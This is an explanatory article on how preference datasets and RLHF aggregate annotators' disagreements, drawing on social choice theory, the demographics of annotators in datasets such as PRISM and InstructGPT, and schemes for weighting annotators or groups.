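# Whose views a preference dataset represents: weighting and social choice in pluralistic alignment

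## What is a preference dataset, and why is training on one a kind of vote?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, responses, and people's ratings of the responses or choices between them. AI companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on these datasets so that the models give answers people prefer. The people who supply these judgments, called annotators, often disagree. Training still produces a single model, so the training method has to settle each disagreement, whether or not anyone chose how.

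Pluralistic alignment research aims to train or design models that represent real differences in human values instead of averaging them out. Much of it draws on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Social choice theorists developed their results for elections, committees and welfare policy, but the results also bear on language models because fitting one model to many people's choices combines their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a "hidden ballot" in the loss function, the formula that training minimises.

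*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) represents each record in a preference dataset as a prompt, the response the annotator preferred, and the one the annotator rejected. This minimal form leaves out the annotator's reasons, identity and strength of feeling. Some datasets store such details, but the usual training objective doesn't use them.

Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down in advance everything that makes an answer good. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for goals that developers cannot state as a formula. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it.

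### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and developers then train it further in stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, describes a typical open recipe. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule, rather than an annotator, marks each answer right or wrong. Such a rule works for mathematics problems and for instructions that a program can check. Preference data matter most where no comparable rule exists, as with tact, political balance, or how to talk to someone in mourning.

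In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of preference training, developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model gives each response a single score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

The usual reward model rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(a) and r(b) be the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that an annotator prefers a to b at

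P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability that the formula gives to an annotator preferring the higher-scored response depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which is the sum over all comparisons of the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice.

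In the next step, the language model learns to earn high scores, while a separate penalty of strength β keeps it close to its starting point. The size of β strongly affects what happens to a minority's preference. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, *a* and *b*, which are equally likely at the start, and 60% of annotators prefer *a*. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Under Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the optimal trained model, training multiplies the odds of *a* over *b* by exp(0.41/β). With β at 1, the trained model answers with *a* 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. With β at 0.1, it answers with *a* about 98% of the time, even though the score gap is the same. Halpern and colleagues warn of this effect, in which aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can grow when the language model trains against it.

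Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO has the same objective and assumes the same preference model as the approach that uses a reward model, so training still has to resolve the same disagreements.

### Is disagreement noise?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one true score and that annotators disagree only because they sometimes pick the lower-scoring response by chance. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this as assuming that human preferences reflect a single ground-truth reward, up to noise. Under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable, and hiring more of them only improves the estimate of that reward.

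For factual questions, a theorem supports the view. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered jurors who each have the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of one another. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors and about 98% of the time with 101. The argument requires a fact that holds independently of the vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. It can therefore apply to a vote on whether an answer contains an arithmetic error, but it is hard to apply to a vote on whether a message of condolence should mention God.

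Only some of the disagreement in real datasets looks like error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of responses and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Leaving out cases where annotators saw only ties or slight differences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with two sensible readings accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in a response, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, for 14% and 24%. By their count, over 75% of the disagreements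 involved individual tastes.

These shares come from small samples that three of the researchers labelled by hand, with only moderate agreement among themselves. The study gives good evidence that most disagreement is not carelessness, but much weaker evidence that most of it concerns values, since a preference for short answers is very different from a moral conviction. Some disagreements clearly touch on values, such as those over which of two refusals was better. These made up 20% of the MultiPref sample but none of the HelpSteer2 sample, so the conflicts that appear seem to depend a good deal on which prompts and responses a dataset contains.

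Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on both datasets. The models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators had split as when they had agreed, and training on every individual judgment instead of the majority choice did not fix this. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, one large public reward model gave its favoured response an average 76% chance of being preferred. The original release of HelpSteer2 had dropped the pairs with high disagreement.

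The view that disagreement is noise is still current. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that, in the worst case, close to 50% of the labels in public preference datasets are noisy. At 50%, purely random errors would make a label on a two-way choice no more informative than a coin toss. The paper acknowledges that preference data rest on subjective evaluation, and any method that flags labels for disagreeing with the rest will also flag the sincere judgments of a minority.

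Some judgments may reflect neither an error nor a value. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In each case, an annotator had scored the identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes (answers from people with no real preference to report) and 14 as preferences that the annotator had formed on the spot. These proportions do not describe PRISM as a whole, because the researchers picked the cases for their inconsistency.

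Their analysis of a second dataset, PluriHarms, bears more directly on whose views count. Annotators there rate how harmful a prompt is, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts. In this case, a developer who filtered out unreliable annotators to clean the data would also have moved the result toward people who see more harm, perhaps without realizing it.

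Accounting for disagreement during data collection is not enough either. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that a method can attend to diversity and still fail to be pluralistic if it reduces several acceptable responses to one target.

### Profiles, majorities and Arrow's theorem

When people sincerely disagree, there is no true score to estimate, so the task is to combine their preferences. Social choice theorists start with a preference profile, which lists each person's ranking of the options. A majority comparison takes two options and counts how many people prefer each. A Condorcet winner is an option that wins a majority comparison against every other option.

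A group's majority preferences may not form a consistent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example, in which three people rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent. A reward model cannot represent a cycle because its scores are numbers, and numbers have an order. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, a fitted Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split every time, although two thirds of the people agree on each pair. Cycles would be common in large groups if every possible combination of individual rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

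Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other rule could avoid the trouble. Arrow considered rules that turn any profile into a collective ranking and set out conditions that, in their modern form, number five:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
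- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others think.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place any further option.

Arrow proved that with more than two options no rule meets all five.

Arrow's theorem does not show that fair collective choice is impossible, though people sometimes read it that way. With two options, majority rule meets every condition. With more, a rule can still meet the other conditions if only some combinations of rankings are allowed. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority cycles cannot arise when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite, at least with an odd number of voters.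 Most familiar voting methods give up independence instead. A method can also collect more than rankings, such as grades or measures of well-being that can be compared between people. Arrow's framework excludes such information because he thought comparisons of that kind meaningless.

The theorem applies even less directly to language models. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but a model can produce an endless variety of responses and changes while the data is being collected. An and Du therefore treat results like Arrow's as suggestive rather than conclusive for RLHF, though they still warn that no aggregation rule will have every desirable property.

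### A grieving user and three groups of annotators

As a running example, suppose a user whose mother has just died asks a chatbot for advice on getting through the next few weeks. The user does not mention religion. Response x is secular and covers sleep, friends and counselling. Response y offers practical help and also mentions faith. Response z is religious and centres on prayer and the hope of reunion. The annotators fall into three groups.

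| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | x (secular) | y (faith and practical help) | z (religious) |
| 30% | y | z | x |
| 10% | z | y | x |

The 60% prefer x to both y and z, so x wins both its majority comparisons by 60 to 40 and is the Condorcet winner. Response y beats z by 90 to 10. The profile contains no cycle, as expected from Black's result, because the responses run from secular to religious with y in the middle and all three groups have single-peaked preferences along that line.

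The case for choosing x is that a majority prefers it in every direct contest, so any other choice overrules 60% of the annotators. The case against is that 40% rank x last, while nobody ranks y last. The rankings don't show how much the choice matters to each person. The majority might find y nearly as good as x, while the rest find x cold at the worst moment of someone's life. Or members of the majority might have had religion pressed on them at a funeral and would find y painful. The rankings would be the same in both cases. Standard training does not reliably pick a Condorcet winner such as x either, since under idealised conditions it follows the Borda rule, which ranks a response by how often annotators prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. A model also need not give everyone the same answer. It could set out several views, adapt to the user's own, or vary its answers in proportion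 to opinion in the population.

### Where influence enters

An election usually has a register of voters and a published counting rule. In preference training, the decisions about whose judgments count and how to combine them are spread across the pipeline, and developers often make them for reasons of cost or convenience.

Recruitment is the first step, and it can change the winner. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the people an AI system will affect from the smaller group who give feedback, often workers from platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Upwork. If secular-first annotators made up 45% of the recruited pool instead of 60%, with the difference going to the other two groups, y would beat x by 55 to 45 and become the Condorcet winner.

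The number of comparisons each person completes matters just as much, because the loss function adds up comparisons, not people. An annotator who completes 500 comparisons contributes ten times as many terms to the loss as one who completes 50. The number of terms is a large part of a person's effective weight, which is the share of the training signal they actually contribute, but not all of it.

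The prompts determine which disagreements appear in a preference dataset. A dataset full of coding questions contains little about mourning, so on that subject the reward model must extrapolate from the rest of the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model has to generalise to new prompts, to new responses, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population.

The candidate responses also limit which preferences annotators can express. Developers commonly sample these responses from the model being trained. If that model never produces anything like y, annotators can choose only between the secular and the religious answer, and the 30% whose first choice is y cannot record it.

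Developers can also multiply some people's or groups' terms in the loss function by explicit weights to make up for an unbalanced pool of annotators. Dropping an annotator as unreliable is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero.

The aggregation rule can change the outcome even when every ballot stays the same. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, so a 60 to 40 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Conitzer and colleagues apply three established voting methods, the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs, to one set of 23 voters' rankings of three options, and each method puts a different option first.

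## Whose judgments do the existing datasets record?

The preference datasets behind the first feedback-trained language models came from very few people. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers hired and trained their own annotators, 21 of whom answered an optional survey about their backgrounds. The researchers wrote that where people might disagree about how a model should behave, the annotators should include members of the groups the model will affect. They reported that their own annotators were more likely to be White and American.

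*WebGPT* (2021) describes a system that answered questions using a web browser. Its data came from 56 contractors. The five most active supplied about half, averaging roughly 10% each, while the others averaged about 1%.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives demographic details for the 19 who answered a survey. About three quarters of them were under 35 and none was 65 or over. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), which reviews the public documentation for six families of language models, reports that OpenAI screened applicants mainly by testing whether they agreed with the researchers about which content was sensitive and which responses were better. Such a test can exclude people who sincerely disagree before they record any comparisons.

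Even this much detail later became rare. Chalkidis found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had described parts of their early data collection well but disclosed nothing about who the annotators were for recent models. The data had also become increasingly synthetic. According to Meta's documentation, for example, models generated most of Llama 3's training data. The review covers only what companies chose to publish up to September 2025, so it can't show whether their annotator pools have become broader or narrower.

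### Annotators and public opinion

A small pool would matter less if its views resembled those of the public. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to opinion polls. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, the study measured how closely the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers matched the distribution of a group's actual answers. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they are as far apart as the answer scale allows.

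Most of the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback did not do better. OpenAI's davinci, trained only to predict text, scored 0.77 with both liberals and very conservative people. With the later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, the score fell to 0.72 with liberals and further, to 0.66, with very conservative people. The pattern for income was similar, with davinci slightly closer to the poorest households and text-davinci-003 slightly closer to the richest.

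Part of the poor fit came from overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, such as approval when the question was about Joe Biden. It reproduced the most common liberal answer but not the disagreement among liberals.

Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that the groups whose views were closest to those of OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. They also found that every model poorly matched the views of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent worshippers, and suggested that such people may be hard to recruit through crowdwork companies.

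The evidence that annotators caused the mismatch is only suggestive. The researchers acknowledged that OpenAI has not disclosed who supplied the data for its production models. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the models trained only to predict text, so human feedback does not always shift opinions in this direction. And since the text-only models also matched older and widowed people poorly, some of the gap must come from their training text. Chalkidis cites a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues in support of the finding about liberal, well-educated and high-income groups, but the scores above describe models that are now several generations old.

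### PRISM

To find out whose views a dataset contains, researchers need to know who made each judgment. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links each rating from its 1,500 annotators to a profile of the person who gave it. The annotators were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Before they saw any responses, they answered questions about their background and described their values in their own words.

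The researchers then asked each annotator to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to the annotator, and two about something on which people in their community or country disagree. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the annotator rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to the annotator. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. In late 2023, the researchers collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models and 68,371 rated responses. They gave no guidelines on what makes a response good, because they wanted the annotators' own views.

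All annotators came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. In the United States (386 people) and the United Kingdom (341), Prolific matched the sample to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues ran separate studies by country and balanced the numbers of men and women where they could. They also divided the participant slots among world regions so that the countries with the most workers would not dominate.

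The table compares PRISM with four earlier projects, including Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind. The figures come from a comparison by Kirk and colleagues and cover only people who gave demographic details.

| Project | People | Living in the US | White | With a degree | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation (2020) | 21 | 60% | 43% | 85% | 0% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 19 | 17% | 32% | 89% | 0% |
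| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 28 | 100% | 68% | 71% | 0% |
| Sparrow (2022) | 533 | 0% | 81% | 100% | 3% |
| PRISM (2023) | 1,500 | 26% | 65% | 59% | 7% |

Everyone who gave feedback on Sparrow lived in the United Kingdom, and the 28 people who supplied most of the feedback for Anthropic's assistant all lived in the United States. PRISM's participants are more varied in most respects, though they are still mostly White and well educated.

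PRISM's annotators also disagreed about how important it is for a model to reflect their own values or culture. When Kirk and colleagues asked them to rate this, the average was 54 out of 100, with a wide spread. Factual accuracy averaged 89, and far fewer annotators thought it unimportant.

### Do different people ask about different things?

Annotators in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so who was recruited could affect which subjects the dataset covers. Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening prompts into 22 topics, leaving about 30% unsorted. They tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted a person's choice of topic, controlling for the type of conversation.

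Some of these traits predicted which topics annotators raised. Women and non-binary annotators raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men. Older annotators asked more about elections and travel, and Black annotators asked less about climate change than White annotators. Annotators born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region. Of the estimated effects, 11% were statistically significant at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%.

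The instructions had a clearer effect. Conversations about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict came disproportionately from cases where annotators were asked to discuss a controversial subject. When they could talk about anything, they leaned towards recipes, travel and popular culture. A developer who recruits diverse annotators but lets them write about anything may therefore collect little evidence on the subjects that divide them.

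People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same questions. Among small clusters of very similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. One cluster, around "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven non-religious people. Annotators still preferred different responses when the prompts were the same, so differences in topic do not explain all of the disagreement.

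### Do groups rank the models differently?

For the second analysis, Kirk and colleagues used 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people, chosen so that each person had contributed equal numbers of the three types. They turned the ratings into pairwise contests between models and treated a gap of less than about five points as a tie. Their ranking method can be pictured as a process that starts with one model, repeatedly draws a challenger at random, and switches to the challenger with a probability equal to its share of wins against the current model. A model's score is the long-run share of time the process spends on it.

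The rankings depended on who was rating the models and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among people from the United States, llama-7b fell seven among those from Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven among those from Africa. The model zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations but not in open-ended ones, while claude-2 did the opposite.

The regional results are weak evidence of regional preferences. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random from the whole pool, support for the ten leading models was fairly even, so a ranking based on 100 people is largely noise. PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and a shift of seven places in groups this small could reflect either a real regional preference or just who happened to take part.

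The annotators also rewarded some things that had little to do with values. Longer responses scored higher, and refusals scored about nine points lower than other responses after adjusting for length and formatting. Together, the tested features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores.

### How does the choice of sample affect everyone else?

In their third analysis, Kirk and colleagues examined what happens when one group chooses a model that others then have to use. They drew a sample of annotators, found the model those annotators rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited a wider population. They measured this "welfare" by the average rating people gave the model and by how often people chose its response as the best on their screen. They drew representative samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and samples of 100 made up only of men, only of White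 people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

Models chosen using small samples were more likely to suit the population badly. Restricting the sample to one group tended to leave people outside that group worse off. For the US population as a whole, a representative sample of 100 gave better results than a sample of 100 men.

The all-White sample seemed to do better than the representative sample on average across the whole US population, but it left non-White people worse off, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the sample that excluded them.

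No model satisfied most people either. The most popular one in the US sample was chosen 45% of the time when it appeared, usually against three others. Random choice among four would give 25%. Results for the United Kingdom were similar.

These experiments only select from 21 finished models. Training a new model on each group's feedback instead could produce larger or smaller differences. Kirk and colleagues also caution that their samples are too small to be representative on traits they did not measure, and that groups may favour different models because they have different kinds of conversations.

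### Training models on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The researchers supplied all 1,761 pairs of prompts and responses, so, unlike in PRISM, a group's ratings did not depend on what its members chose to discuss. About three people rated each pair, and they gave different ratings in 85% of cases.

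Several differences between groups remained after the researchers controlled for other traits. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black annotators rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White annotators did. People aged 51 to 60 found them 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. Agreement within each group was also low, so someone's gender, politics or ethnicity is a poor guide to their individual judgment.

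Ali and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from each of two contrasting groups, and repeated this with seven base models. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and on Black annotators' ratings was similar.

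Conservatives and Black annotators had rated the responses higher for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because generous annotators give high ratings to responses that GPT-4o-mini would score low, and the trained model learns to produce more of them. The scores therefore show that the choice of group changes the model, but not that one group's feedback is better. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applies a single standard of emotional awareness, and the annotators disagreed about that standard.

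### What happens when developers discard disagreement

Ali and colleagues also kept the same annotators but changed how the training data handled their disagreements about toxicity. The table gives the average change in toxicity compared with untrained versions of the same models.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each response | −0.229 |
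| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Keep one annotator's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority rating. Some of that advantage might come from having about three times as many ratings to learn from. But averaging leaves only one number per response, as a majority vote does, and it worked almost as well as keeping everything, which suggests that quantity is not the main reason. In both of the successful methods, a dissenting rating still affects the result. If two people rate a response 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1, but the average is about 2.3.

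Requiring full agreement had the weakest effect, which is unsurprising because it discards about 85% of the responses. The original release of HelpSteer2 used a milder form of this filter.

The experiment measured toxicity rather than representation, so a less toxic model may still ignore what a minority wants on other subjects. A minority that finds a response harmless also has no reason to want a training method that suppresses it. The study covers only two countries and prompts about gender, and its largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its finding about disagreement is still useful to developers, because they have already paid for the individual ratings and can keep them at almost no extra cost.

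### Who is missing, and why

A dataset's target population is the people whose views it should represent. Coverage is the extent to which those people's views appear in the data at all. For a general-purpose chatbot, the target population might be everyone who uses it or everyone it affects. No existing dataset comes close to covering either group. PRISM's unusually thorough documentation shows how people end up missing from a dataset.

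The language requirement excludes the most people. Kirk and colleagues accepted only people fluent in English, and 99% of the text in PRISM is in English. The 67 annotators who lived in Mexico can therefore represent only Mexicans who are fluent in English and do paid tasks online, and perhaps not very well.

The task also excluded people who lacked the time or equipment for it. It took 70 minutes on average. People without internet access could not take part, nor could those who get online only by phone, because the task did not work on mobile devices.

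Prolific's membership is uneven. About two thirds of its fluent English speakers lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. Of the world's seven most populous countries, only the United States had any residents in PRISM. A few annotators had been born in the other six (India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) but had moved away. Regional quotas could not solve this, because they only select from people already on the platform. Labels such as "Africa" and "Middle East" can hide the problem, since most of PRISM's African annotators were born in South Africa and 94% of its Middle Eastern annotators were born in Israel.

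To avoid filling the national samples with expatriates, Kirk and colleagues also asked Prolific for people who lived in the country of their birth. This rule would have turned many immigrants away, although some of Prolific's records were wrong or out of date, and 12% of the annotators had in fact moved.

Even the census-matched samples had gaps. When places for people over 65 take too long to fill, Prolific gives them to other groups. The US sample had too many White and middle-aged people, and no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Kirk and colleagues could bring the samples closer to the census only by dropping people, which left 230 in the United States and 243 in the United Kingdom. They had not matched the samples on politics, education or income.

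Some groups are barely represented. PRISM includes 21 widowed people, 31 Muslims and 5 Hindus. The grieving user in the earlier example might well want to hear from people who have lost a husband or wife, but 21 are too few to show how widowed people's preferences vary by age, faith or country.

This kind of check is impossible with many datasets. Among the six model families that Chalkidis reviewed, only Anthropic's had a public preference dataset, of about 160,000 pairs of chosen and rejected dialogues. Researchers cannot tell from such pairs alone whether 1,000 choices came from 1,000 people or from one. A separate survey of the workforce, like the one for InstructGPT, shows the makeup of the pool but not who made which choice. Researchers need an anonymous identifier for each annotator to measure how much each person contributed, and demographic details to see which groups were absent.

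### Missing or outvoted

A group can lose influence because its members' judgments were never collected, or because they were collected but outnumbered by those of a larger group. The resulting model can look the same in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies.

In the example of the grieving user, 10% of annotators prefer the religious response z to the mixed response y, and the other 90% prefer y. If a developer records everyone's choices and then keeps only the majority label for each pair, the 10% are outvoted. Their choices remain in the original records, so the developer can later count them differently, for instance by keeping every choice or giving the group more weight, as researchers have since done with PRISM.

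Now suppose the 10% do not use crowdwork platforms and never take part. The majority labels stay the same, with x beating both alternatives and y beating z, but the individual records now show everyone preferring y to z. An analyst looking for disagreement on that pair would find none. No method of counting could recover the missing preference, so the developer would have to find those people and ask them.

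The two problems often occur together. No annotator in InstructGPT's survey was 65 or over, so older people appear to have been missing. PRISM has 106 participants in that age group, enough to analyse as a group but only 7% of the total, so they would lose almost any vote on which they disagreed with everyone else. In PRISM's welfare experiment, non-White Americans were missing from the all-White samples and a minority in the representative ones. Better recruitment gets such groups into the data, but someone still has to decide how much their preferences should count.

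## How do weights over people, groups and prompts change the result?

A developer who doesn't set weights still uses them implicitly. Suppose 100 annotators compare pairs of condolence messages, one short and one longer. Group A has 80 members, who complete 10 comparisons each and choose the longer message in 42% of them. Group B has 20 members, who complete 5 comparisons each and choose the longer message in 90% of them. Whether the longer message has majority support depends on whether the developer gives equal weight to each comparison, each person or each group.

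| What counts equally | Group A's share of the weight | Group B's share of the weight | Support for the longer message | How often the trained model sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 89% | 11% | 47.3% | 26% |
| Each annotator | 80% | 20% | 51.6% | 65% |
| Each group | 50% | 50% | 66.0% | 99.9% |

Ordinary training produces the first row, because 800 of the 900 terms in the loss come from group A. The last column applies Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the optimal trained model, with β = 0.1 and both messages equally likely at the start. At that setting, a four-point shift in support is enough to change which message the model usually sends.

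None of the three weightings is a neutral default. Counting comparisons equally favours people with more spare time, and counting annotators equally favours whichever group the developer recruited most heavily. Counting groups equally makes the result depend on how the developer draws the boundaries between them. If the developer split group A into four groups of 20 with the same views, each of the five groups would get a fifth of the weight, and support would fall back to 51.6%.

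Real datasets can be more lopsided than this. In WebGPT's, five people held about half of the weight.

### How a weight enters the loss

Developers can replace these accidental weights with chosen ones. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use a loss of this form:

L = (1/W) × Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢⱼ is the ordinary loss on the j-th comparison from annotator i, Nᵢ is the number of comparisons that annotator completed, wᵢ is the annotator's weight, and W is the sum of all the weights. Dividing by Nᵢ normalises each annotator's contribution, so if every wᵢ is 1, someone with 500 comparisons has the same influence as someone with 50. If wᵢ equals Nᵢ, the normalisation cancels out and the result is ordinary training.

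Weights change how strongly each comparison pulls on the model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the pull is proportional to the comparison's weight times the probability the model currently gives the opposite choice. Suppose choices of the longer message hold a share s of the total weight, and the model predicts that choice with probability p. The pull towards the longer message is then s(1 − p), and the pull towards the shorter one is (1 − s)p. These are equal when p = s, so the model's prediction settles at the longer message's share of the weight.

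An annotator's effective weight therefore changes during training. A choice that the model already predicts with 90% probability affects the training update only a fifth as much as one it predicts with 50%. The balance also requires the two groups to judge the same pair of responses, or pairs that the model treats alike. If they judge responses to very different prompts, a flexible model can fit both sets of choices, so the weights matter less.

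Weights calculated for people produce the wrong result if a developer applies them to raw comparisons. To give groups A and B equal influence, each member of B must count four times as much as each member of A. But each member of B completed half as many comparisons. Multiplying B's raw comparisons by four would give B only a third of the total weight, and support would be 58% instead of 66%.

### Weighting annotators to match a population

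Survey researchers have long used weights to correct samples that do not resemble the public. The simplest method, post-stratification, divides people into groups called strata and gives each person in stratum s the weight

w = Pₛ / Sₛ

where Pₛ is the stratum's share of the target population and Sₛ is its share of the sample. If people over 50 make up 40% of the population but 10% of the annotators, each of them gets a weight of 4.

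Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) applied this formula to annotators in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. In their worked example, one type of annotator makes up two thirds of the pool and another makes up one third, while the population is evenly split. The formula gives weights of 0.75 and 1.5. Only the ratio matters, so the researchers multiplied both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, then included every judgment from the rarer type twice.

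They tested the method with simulated annotators. They started from 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real judgments of whether it was offensive, and simulated a population in which half the people were less likely than those judges to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained a small language model to classify tweets using a balanced pool, two pools with too few of the more sensitive annotators, and a pool corrected by weighting.

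With the unbalanced pools, the model's probabilities were further from the share of people who had found each tweet offensive, and the error grew as the gap between the two types widened. The corrected pool did about as well as the balanced one. The model's accuracy at sorting tweets into offensive and inoffensive was almost the same for every pool, because a model that estimates 70% when 80% of people find a tweet offensive still classifies it correctly.

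A developer who checks only how often a reward model matches the majority's choice could miss the same kind of error, and a low β would then magnify it.

The results were weaker for hate speech, a rarer label, where the correction helped only on tweets over which people were closely divided. The simulation also favoured the method, because annotators differed systematically only in the trait used for weighting. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen traits correlate with people's judgments.

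Post-stratification on several traits requires the population share of every combination, such as religious women over 65 without a degree. Raking requires only the shares for each trait separately. The developer adjusts the weights until the first trait matches the population, then adjusts them for the second, which throws off the first match slightly, and repeats this until all the traits match.

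Suppose the population is half religious and half under 50, and a pool of 100 annotators looks like this:

| | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 50 or over | 20 | 10 |

Adjusting for age leaves religious annotators with 47.6% of the weight. Adjusting for religion raises their share to 50% but lowers the under-50s' share to 49.1%. After a few more rounds, both totals match the population, and the 20 older religious annotators hold about 35% of the weight. If older religious people really made up 40% of the population, raking would not reveal the gap, because both totals would still be correct.

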